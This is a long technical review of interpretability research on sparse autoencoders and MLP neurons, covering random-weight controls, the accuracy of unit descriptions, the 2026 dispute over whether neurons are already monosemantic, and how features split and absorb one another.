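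The shuffled model had a higher median automated score for activations than the real one, mainly because many of its units were active on a single token, such as "span", "file" or "nature". A token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, so even random weights give it a fairly consistent activation vector. Most tokens are rare, so a set of units with one for each common token can be a good sparse code. Such units are very easy to describe and predict. The real model had fewer single-token units, and they were more likely to respond to other tokens when weakly active.

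Bricken and colleagues separated single-token units from the rest, counting a unit as single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 of its strongest examples. Among the remaining units, those from the real model scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. Many of these shuffled units responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of broad categories such as LaTeX or code, and the researchers could not find convincing interpretations for them. The real model's units also received higher human ratings. In the test with logits, the shuffled model's median accuracy was 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

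From this, Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens does. They added that the weights after the MLP layer play no part in training the autoencoder, so if a unit has interpretable effects on the output, those effects must come from the model. This is a good argument for units such as A/1/3450, whose effects they tested, but it does not make the automated activation score reliable, since that score had ranked a useless network above a trained one. They accepted that the large number of single-token units fits the hypothesis that dictionary learning finds features of the dataset and not the transformer's own representations.

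### Random transformers at a larger scale

The shuffled model had only one layer, and a random deep network might scramble its input too much to leave any readable units. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions. The first was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except the token embeddings and the final matrix that produces the logits.

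The test also included a control in which the score should fail. It used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

For each autoencoder, the language model Llama 3.1 70B described 100 units, then used each description to judge whether the unit was active on the marked tokens in a text. The random models scored about as well as the trained ones in many settings, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained models had a clearer advantage at the smallest sizes, and the gap narrowed as model size increased. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of trained and random models about equally well.

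In Bricken and colleagues' automated scoring, the logit test distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, but the activation test gave the random model the higher median score. Heap and colleagues write that the automated scores distinguished the two models. The two studies therefore agree more than this account suggests, even though Heap and colleagues mostly used TopK autoencoders and Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty.

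Descriptions can make simple units look more sophisticated, as examples in the later study show. In one of the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, a unit's three strongest examples all contained the token "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described the unit as "nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". Someone who read only the description might think this random network represented an abstract concept of authority.

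To measure the difference, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each unit's activation over the different tokens in its strongest examples. Entropy is zero for a unit that is active on only one token and rises as the activation is spread over more. In the trained models it increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models it was usually lower and did not increase in this way. In Pythia-6.9B, only the trained version had units that were active on many different tokens and were also well described. The average score did not reveal these units because it also included the many that respond to one token.

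The reason a random network has readable units is less certain. Token embeddings may already be sparse sums of features. If an embedding is x = Df, where D contains the directions and f is a sparse code, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)f, which is the same sparse code with different directions. An autoencoder could find this code even though W is untrained. Alternatively, random layers may make activations look sparse. In a toy experiment with L1 autoencoders, Heap and colleagues passed sparse sums and Gaussian noise through a small random network. The sparse sums were much easier than the noise to code with few units before the network, but the difference was small afterwards. They leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

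According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others thought the results were valid but partly reflected the scoring method rather than the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues' own claim is similarly limited. They argue that a high average score cannot show that autoencoders find more in trained transformers than in random ones, but they do not argue that autoencoders find nothing more.

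Results from chess support this limited reading. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work by Karvonen and others in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in a transformer trained on chess games than in one with random weights. A knight fork, for example, does not correspond to a rare token in a game's record, so a network has to compute it. Trained transformers should beat random controls most easily when the concepts are not already visible in the input.

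### Random directions in a trained transformer

A second kind of control keeps the trained transformer and randomises part of the autoencoder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used three versions. In the first, the decoder's directions are random and fixed. In the second, called soft-frozen, each decoder direction can turn during training but must stay within about 37 degrees of its random starting point. In the third, the encoder rows are random and fixed, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

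The table gives the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 units, 160 of them active per token, trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing accuracy measures how well the best single unit identifies properties of a text, such as its language or sentiment. The editing score measures whether changing units alters one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

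| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described 200 units of each kind, then used each description to tell 50 texts that activated the unit from 50 that did not. Average accuracy was 0.90 for fully trained units and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. The paper concludes that the random baselines match trained autoencoders, so passing the usual tests does not show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

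That conclusion is somewhat too strong. No single baseline matched the trained autoencoder on every test, since the frozen decoder was the best baseline for probing and the soft-frozen decoder was the best for editing. Across all models and layers, the trained autoencoders had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

The soft-frozen directions are also far from random. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to it at first. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 with that feature. More importantly, both versions with a restricted decoder still had an encoder that was free to learn, and the encoder determines when a unit is active. The interpretability test uses only when units are active, so these versions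 could pass it with a well-trained encoder even if their decoder directions were poor.

The frozen encoder is a better control for readability because its units respond to random projections of the activation vector. Only about 30 per cent of these units had an accuracy above 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Cunningham and colleagues also found lower scores for random directions. Learned units are therefore easier to describe than random ones, but some random projections are readable too, so a few hand-picked examples from a large dictionary prove very little.

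Probing has a similar weakness, because with tens of thousands of units to choose from, one will probably match a given property fairly well by chance. The probing and editing scores may also be too imprecise to compare trained autoencoders with random baselines. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, and found that two should not be used and that the others were noisier and worse at telling autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed. If a test cannot separate good autoencoders from mediocre ones, a small gap between a trained autoencoder and a random baseline is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

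*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested autoencoders explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found three), while TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other types between 7 and 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common features. None of these autoencoders used an L1 penalty, and 32 features per dimension is a hard test, but the experiment clearly shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct its data well with mostly wrong directions. The paper presents its results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not as a verdict against autoencoders.

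On some tasks, learned units do much better than random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) matches symbols by the units active on them, giving more weight to rare units. The paper compares a learned dictionary of 131,072 units with a random encoder of the same width, adjusted to have nearly the same average number of active units. It concludes that the result depends on the learned units, and that sparsity and the extra weight for rare units are not enough. The random encoder was an imperfect control, because 11 per cent of its units were never active in the sample used for the adjustment, and half of the symbol tokens activated 50 or fewer. Still, random directions seem less likely to pass a task that needs many units to be right at once than a test that picks the best unit out of thousands.

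Some researchers now build random controls into their experiments from the start. *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026), a study of a network for particle physics, also trains every autoencoder on activations from an untrained version of the network, and on real activations in which each dimension has been shuffled separately across tokens. Shuffling keeps each dimension's values but destroys the relations between dimensions, so a unit that depends on a direction spanning several dimensions should disappear.

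### What a readable description leaves open

The random controls test where a pattern comes from, but a description may claim too much for a unit even if the pattern is real and the transformer has learned it. Cunningham and colleagues found a unit that was active almost only on apostrophes and, more weakly, on similar punctuation. It was not active on all apostrophes, though. Another unit responds to those in "we'll" and similar words, and a third to those in "don't" and "won't". Calling the first one "the apostrophe unit" would be misleading, because it is highly specific to apostrophes but not sensitive to all of them.

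Nobody can write a detector for abstract concepts, so Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate texts that activated a unit in Claude 3 Sonnet. The ratings ran from 0, if the proposed concept was irrelevant to the text, to 3, if it clearly identified the activating words. The test covered four units chosen for their simple meanings, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge and one for brain science. The ratings measure specificity across weak and strong activations, but not sensitivity, because they cover only texts that activate the unit.

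Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested sensitivity without a detector or a description. A language model writes new texts with the same meaning as the ones that activate a unit, and the researchers check whether the unit is active on them. Many units that looked interpretable often stayed inactive. Human judges confirmed that the new texts resembled the originals, so the failures were due to the units rather than the texts. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven types of autoencoder.

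Low sensitivity limits what one can infer from an inactive unit. When a highly specific unit for deception is active, the text probably concerns deception, but the text may still concern deception when the unit is inactive, because another unit or none may represent it. Anyone who wants to use a unit to detect a concept therefore needs to know its sensitivity, which neither its description nor the examples that activate it most strongly can show.

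If a description predicts a unit's activations on new text, including weak ones, that is good evidence that the unit follows a pattern a person can put into words. It is not evidence that the transformer learned the pattern, because a unit for the word "span" in a shuffled network would pass the same test. The case for A/1/3450 is stronger because removing the unit makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, and forcing it on makes the model write Arabic. Few units have been tested this thoroughly, so most descriptions in a dictionary are still hypotheses.

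## Whether concepts sit in neurons or in directions spread across them

Training an autoencoder is worthwhile only if a transformer's own neurons are a poor unit of analysis. The argument against neurons is that they mix unrelated concepts, that superposition causes the mixing, and that a sparse dictionary undoes it. Bricken and colleagues defended this argument with a one-layer model, although one of their experiments cast doubt on superposition as the cause. In October and November 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire challenged all three claims.

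### The neurons behind the Arabic direction

A direction aligned with a single neuron would have a coefficient of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others. Bricken and colleagues found that the direction of the Arabic-script unit, A/1/3450, has coefficients of at least 0.1 for 27 neurons. The neuron whose activation correlates best with the unit's responds to many non-English languages, so the layer has no neuron for Arabic alone.

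A random direction in 512 dimensions would typically have about 12 coefficients of that size, counting both signs, compared with 27 for the Arabic direction. The Arabic direction therefore favours some neurons more than chance would, but it is still far from any single neuron. This spread is typical. In Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, about 92 per cent of the directions were dense, with their weight spread over many neurons.

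A direction can be dense even when each neuron has a clear role. The L1 penalty applies to the activations of the autoencoder's units and not to the entries of the decoder, so nothing in the training favours directions with few neurons. A direction also includes whatever else in the layer tends to change when the unit is active. Suppose one neuron responds to non-Latin scripts, another to news from the Middle East and a third to religious texts. Arabic text often activates all three, so a direction for Arabic would have a large coefficient for each. Better evidence than dense directions that neurons mix concepts comes from the neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, and from the low ratings that human and automated judges gave to neurons in general.

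Dense directions also make it harder to explain why a particular neuron is active. If every direction involves many neurons, every neuron's activation is a sum over many directions, so knowing what each direction stands for is not enough. This matters less if the aim is to understand the layer's effect on the rest of the model, which depends only on the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

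### Training a model without superposition

If superposition causes the mixing, a model trained without it should have monosemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues first expected such a model to predict text much worse, but thought it would still be worth building for research. They tried several times to force activations to be sparse during training. Even when only one neuron was active at a time, the neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

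The explanation uses a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. The text has four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each has its own correct next token. When k tokens remain equally likely, the best prediction gives each a probability of 1/k, so the loss is ln k. The last column shows what would happen if training minimised squared error instead.

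| Neuron is on for | Loss when on | Loss when off | Average loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | ln 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0 | ln 3 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | ln 2 | ln 2 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

A neuron that fires only for A allows a perfect prediction a quarter of the time and leaves three candidates otherwise. A neuron that fires for either A or B never allows a perfect prediction, but it always leaves only two candidates, which is better on average. An on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, so a neuron that fires for one rare feature wastes most of its capacity.

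Squared error can give the same score to a neuron that represents one feature and a neuron that mixes several. Bricken and colleagues note that models trained with it may therefore gain nothing from mixing features, and may even do better keeping them separate. But language models are trained on next-token prediction, so the researchers concluded that changes to the architecture could not make one fully monosemantic. The autoencoder is trained with squared error, so its training pushes it less than the transformer's toward units that mix features.

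The example also shows that a dictionary can separate concepts mixed across neurons only if the layer's activations still differ between them. Here the neuron's activation is 1 whether A or B is present, so no autoencoder could distinguish them using this layer's activations. It could only if other neurons kept them separate, for instance if A activated neurons 1 and 2 while B activated neurons 1 and 3.

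Which features share a neuron depends on what they predict. In the example, A could just as well share the neuron with C, because all four features have different next tokens. If A and B had the same next token, a neuron for A and B would have an average loss of 0.35, while one for A and C would stay at 0.69. Training would then put A and B together because they have similar consequences, and a person who understood those consequences might not call the neuron polysemantic.

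### The case that researchers misread the neurons

Nick Cammarata makes a similar point about real networks in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped to find the classic examples of polysemantic neurons in image models, but he argues that he and others misread them. His working hypothesis is that a network's neurons group things for intelligible reasons, and that researchers can study them directly without training a second model.

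The best-known example is the neuron in Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now believes that it detects a V shape common to both. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an account of the essay on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, adds that foxes' pointed faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water also activate the neuron, while round faces, balls and wheels reduce its activation. The V-shape explanation is harder to dismiss because it also fits flames and water jets. Almost any two objects have some property in common, so a shape shared only by cat faces and cars would be a weak explanation.

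Part of the trouble came from the way researchers used to study such neurons, which was to generate the image that activated them most. Inception v1's training data contained many dogs and cats, so the generated images tended to include fur and whiskers even when the neuron was responding to something more general. In a second classic example, the signal for a car seemed to pass into a group of dog neurons, and Cammarata and Chris Olah had interpreted this as superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and 雷峰网 describes the supposed dog neurons as detectors of symmetrical objects that face the camera.

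Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same. Cammarata concludes that faults in the architecture had made the deep layers hard to interpret. When Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general, and the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. Cammarata also cut a layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. Under superposition, neurons in such a crowded layer would be expected to respond to arbitrary mixtures of features. Instead, one of the ten responded to curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles.

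This result and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues can both be right, even though scarce dimensions and rare features led to overlapping directions in the toy models. The features in their basic experiments were independent, so there were no related ones to group, whereas photographs contain many. In further experiments with correlated features, the toy networks sometimes merged related features when they had too few dimensions, much as Cammarata's small layer did.

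Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" to explain neurons that still seem to detect several different things. During training, a neuron starts responding to a pattern close to the one it already detects, then to a pattern close to that one. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination arbitrary.

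The figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". About 90 per cent of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones, and about 7 per cent had two related functions. Cammarata did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

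Different ways of counting explain some of that difference. A neuron with one job at its positive pole and an unrelated job at its negative pole counts as two clean poles, even though it is a single neuron with two jobs. The results also depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both and advises against relying too heavily on the percentages.

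### Measuring what neurons do in a language model

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests the claim more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. Each neuron passes one weighted sum through a smooth variant of ReLU and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

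Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at a time. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass through the model, which raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Most of the neurons' influence came from the highest 3 per cent and the lowest 3 per cent of their activations.

This result helps to answer the objection that Goodfire's descriptions concentrate on strong activations, which can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic. If the weak activations do little, a description that ignores them still covers most of what the neuron contributes. Bricken and colleagues made the same argument for the Arabic unit, most of whose weakest activations were on text in other scripts.

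Tigges and colleagues studied what the strong activations do by tracing which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. They then grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. The researchers used random directions as a baseline. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

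AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. From a description alone, a language model could judge with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage activated the neuron or was random text. In another test, the model predicted a neuron's strong activations token by token. The predictions undid 73 per cent of the damage caused by removing the neuron, where 100 per cent is the most the test could undo. Texts written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

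Telling activating passages from random text is a fairly easy test, and units from autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B averaged 90 per cent on a similar one. The models, texts and methods of description differ, so these scores do not show that neurons are easier to describe than units. But neurons that reach 95 per cent are clearly easier to describe than the 2023 ratings suggested. High scores for units also do not show that a dictionary has undone superposition, because Heap and colleagues found similar automated scores for units from trained transformers and from transformers with random weights.

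*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) independently reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder units, and uses the neurons to trace how a model reaches an answer. If so, sparsity alone is no reason to prefer a learned dictionary in an MLP layer. 雷峰网 reports that, in Cammarata's essay, autoencoder units responded to a several times broader range of inputs than the original neurons did. That would contradict the premise that a dictionary separates what neurons mix, at least for the networks in the comparison.

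### Judging a neuron by what it adds

Another way to study a neuron is to look at its output. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted these vectors in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. The automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention John.

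In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This measure differs from the one that made neurons look polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues mainly asked whether a person could tell from an active neuron what was in the text. The John neuron fails that test because it does not distinguish software from scripture, but it passes a test of whether its contribution to the output makes sense. Passing the second test may be enough for a researcher who wants to explain the model's next token, but detecting discussion of password cracking requires a neuron that passes the first.

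Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, as one would expect if concepts were spread across neurons. However, those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge can therefore be distributed and still be interpretable, just as Arabic text can activate several neurons that each have a clear role.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested practical uses of neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, with mixed results. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the residual stream changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This is a good result because neurons need no extra training, but mixed inputs would be expected to harm detection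 most.

### The replies

The most detailed criticism concerns sparsity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token. Within a model family, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
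| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons for each token, or about 4,600 in each of its 62 layers. Autoencoders usually have fewer than 200 active units per token. This comparison favours autoencoders too much, because their reconstructions usually replace one layer at a time, while this test removed neurons from every layer at once. Still, an explanation with 286,000 neurons for one token would be hard for a person to follow, even if each neuron had a clear description.

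The reply also questions the figure for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent, but they also kept every neuron in a shared expert that processes every token. Counting those neurons, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces the share needed to 12 per cent, which is still sparse, but less so than 7.8 per cent.

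The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends similar tokens to the same expert, that expert's neurons have less chance to respond to others. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This check did not include Goodfire's model, whose routing depends much less on the token. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, which has no router, also found mostly readable poles, so routing cannot explain the whole result.

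The results may also depend on which texts the tests used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they hold for nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on the unusual inputs that people most want explained. The same objection applies to autoencoders, whose units researchers also describe mostly from ordinary text.

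Other researchers doubted that the essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford University regarded it as little more than a hunch, and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. That figure may be compatible with Cammarata's 90 per cent, since labelling each neuron does not explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

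### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute is about what counts as one concept. Nobody denies that the John neuron responds to software and scripture, or that the "iy" neuron also responds to "do it yourself". Goodfire counts a neuron as readable if its strong activations have a few intelligible roles. Bricken and colleagues wanted each unit to respond to one concept and also rated weak activations, so a neuron can meet Goodfire's standard but fail theirs.

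There is also a factual disagreement about whether unrelated concepts share neurons simply for lack of space. The new evidence from image models is strong for the cases that Cammarata studied, and the results from modern language models make frequent arbitrary mixing unlikely among strong activations. This evidence does not show whether such mixing occurred in Bricken and colleagues' model, which had one layer and 512 neurons. Its neuron for many non-English languages fits Cammarata's account of small networks, in which neurons cover coarser concepts. Its neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean does not fit, unless those texts have something in common that the researchers missed. inneratom-ai plans to check the 90 per cent figure for language models directly, in a study in which raters label neurons.

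The type of layer also matters. Goodfire's findings concern MLP neurons, whose activations Bricken and colleagues' autoencoder decomposed. Cunningham and colleagues, and later Templeton and colleagues, worked mainly on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Its individual dimensions have no special status, so they would not necessarily be interpretable even if MLP neurons were.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Superposition in both would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also more necessary in the stream. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million MLP neurons, all of which write to a stream of 5,376 dimensions, so their output vectors must overlap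 even if each neuron represents a single concept. Linsefors also cites a method that splits a model's weights into components. It finds fewer active components than neurons in the MLP layers, so the neurons would not need superposition to represent them.

Most of Elhage and colleagues' toy experiments fit this division, because the layer in which features overlapped had no ReLU and so resembled a residual stream more than a set of neurons. Their experiment with absolute values is an exception, because its 40 ReLU neurons became polysemantic. If Linsefors is right, there is more reason to learn a dictionary for the residual stream than for the MLP layer, where Bricken and colleagues first used one. The neurons' output vectors could supply part of that dictionary, but attention layers, which have no neurons, also write to the stream.

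## Splitting and absorption of overlapping concepts

The number of directions for a concept depends on the size of the dictionary, although a dictionary would be easiest to use if each concept had exactly one. When Bricken and colleagues trained larger dictionaries on the same layer, several narrower units often replaced one broad unit. They called this splitting. Later work found a less visible problem, absorption, in which the broad unit remains but does not activate wherever a certain narrower unit is active.

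### One base64 unit becomes three

In the smallest dictionary, A/0, with 512 units, one unit (A/0/45) seemed to be active on every token of base64 text. In A/1, with 4,096 units, three units together covered those tokens. A/1/2357 was active mostly on letters and A/1/2364 mostly on digits, while A/1/1544 followed no obvious rule. A dictionary of 16,384 units had many more base64 units.

The digit unit probably exists because of how the transformer's text is split into tokens. Adjacent digits in base64 become one token, so "Bq89mp" is split into "Bq", "89" and "mp". If the current token is a single digit, the next one therefore cannot start with a digit. The digit unit and the letter unit make largely the same tokens more likely, but the digit unit gives digits much less weight. This distinction helps predict the next token even when the base64 string is random.

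The clue to the third unit, A/1/1544, was its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces in a row. Base64 can encode ordinary text as well as images or programs, and Bricken and colleagues had not set out to look for units that distinguish between them. When they decoded the strings that activated each unit most strongly, they found readable text in the examples for A/1/1544 but in none of those for the other two.

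Other concepts split in similar ways. In A/0, a unit for "the" in mathematical writing makes words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. In the dictionary of 16,384 units, a unit for "the" in texts about machine learning does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". In a larger dictionary, over a hundred units respond mainly to "the", each in a different context. Units from a small dictionary sometimes merge in a larger one as well as split, so the units do not form a simple tree.

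When Bricken and colleagues plotted the directions from three dictionaries on one map, the base64 units formed a tight cluster and the Arabic units another, so directions for similar concepts are at small angles to one another. Their explanation is that similar units should have similar effects on the output. Any unit for a full stop, for example, should make a space and a capital letter more likely, which requires similar neuron activity. But the L1 penalty can also produce similar directions, even if the model's own features are perpendicular.

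### Why the penalty favours merged directions

Let p be the direction of a general concept, such as a word starting with S, and let c be the direction of a specific concept that occurs only with it, such as the word "short". Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and both concepts have strength 1 when present. One dictionary contains p and c. Another contains p and the merged direction m = (p + c)/√2, which has length 1 and lies halfway between p and c. The table shows the L1 penalty for each code, leaving out the factor λ, if the specific concept is present in half the cases where the general one is.

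| Input | Code with p and c | Cost | Code with p and m | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p alone | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| p and c | (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |
| Average | | 1.5 | | 1.21 |

Both dictionaries have two units and reconstruct both inputs exactly, so their losses differ only in the L1 penalty, which is lower for the merged one. No dictionary that reconstructs both inputs exactly can have a lower loss. When every direction has length one, the activations that reconstruct a vector must add up to at least the vector's length, and p + c has length 1.41.

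The encoder can produce the merged code in one pass, without any biases. If the general unit has the encoder row p − c and the merged unit has the row √2c, their activations are 1 and 0 on p alone, and 0 and 1.41 on p + c. The general unit's decoder direction is still p, but its activation is zero whenever c is present.

Training can reach this solution by small steps. If the specific unit's direction is c + δp, rescaled to length one, the general unit has to supply only the remaining 1 − δ. The cost when both concepts are present is then

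1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and gave a similar proof. Their version does not hold the decoder vectors at length one, so the cost falls all the way to 1, which overstates the saving.

The merged dictionary is exact only because c never occurs alone and the two strengths are equal. Reconstructing c without p would require the code √2m − p, but activations cannot be negative. The best available code activates m at 0.71 and leaves a squared error of 0.5. The same problem arises when c is stronger than p. How often and how completely absorption occurs should therefore depend on how consistently c occurs with p and on their relative strengths.

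Splitting happens for the same reason. If a general concept p always occurs with one of several specific concepts, and each pair has its own merged direction, a separate unit for p is unnecessary. For example, a dictionary might have units for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question mark", but none for punctuation in general.

Even independent concepts can merge if the dictionary has enough units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six units, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active units to represent a blue square, while a dictionary with nine units, one for each combination, needs only one. Merging takes three extra units here, whereas it took none in the example with p and c.

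Replacing L1 does not remove the incentive to merge. If the penalty were on the number of active units, merging would lower the average penalty in the table from 1.5 to 1. In a TopK autoencoder, merging frees one of the k active units to represent something else.

### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, using an L1 autoencoder with four units. One feature was present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they made the second feature occur only with the first, the first feature's unit did not activate whenever the second was present, and the second unit's direction became a mixture of both features. The other two features were unaffected.

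Less rigid relationships between the features led to partial absorption. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its unit had an activation of 0.22 alongside the specific feature, compared with 1.00 without it. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, the unit did not activate. In another test, the specific feature occurred on its own 5 per cent of the time, and the general unit had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK autoencoder.

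For language models, "A is for Absorption" uses a concept whose correct answer is always known, the first letter of a word. The researchers gave Gemma-2-2B a few words with their first letters, then another word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the activation vector. They looked for the matching unit in Google's Gemma Scope autoencoders, which have about 16,000 or 65,000 units. No autoencoder's units matched the probes' accuracy. Sparser autoencoders tended to have units that were rarely wrong when active but missed many words, while less sparse ones tended to have units that caught most of the right words but were also active on many wrong ones.

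In one dictionary for layer 3, unit 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it does not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. Unit 1085 activates instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants. Its direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of unit 6510's, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount along the probe's direction.

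Two interventions showed that the model used this contribution. Removing unit 1085 affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than removing any other unit. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the unit's direction that lay along the probe's direction. This is better evidence than the cosine alone, because two directions can overlap without the overlap affecting the model's output.

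A merged direction can have a cosine as low as 0.12 with the direction for S, compared with 0.71 with p in the table, because a unit for "short" has to represent much more than the word's first letter. If the rest of the unit's direction is perpendicular to the direction for S, that part is about eight times as strong as the S component. Merging then removes about 94 per cent of the L1 penalty for activating the general unit, compared with 59 per cent in the table. Absorption therefore reduces the penalty most when the specific unit is strong and resembles the general one least.

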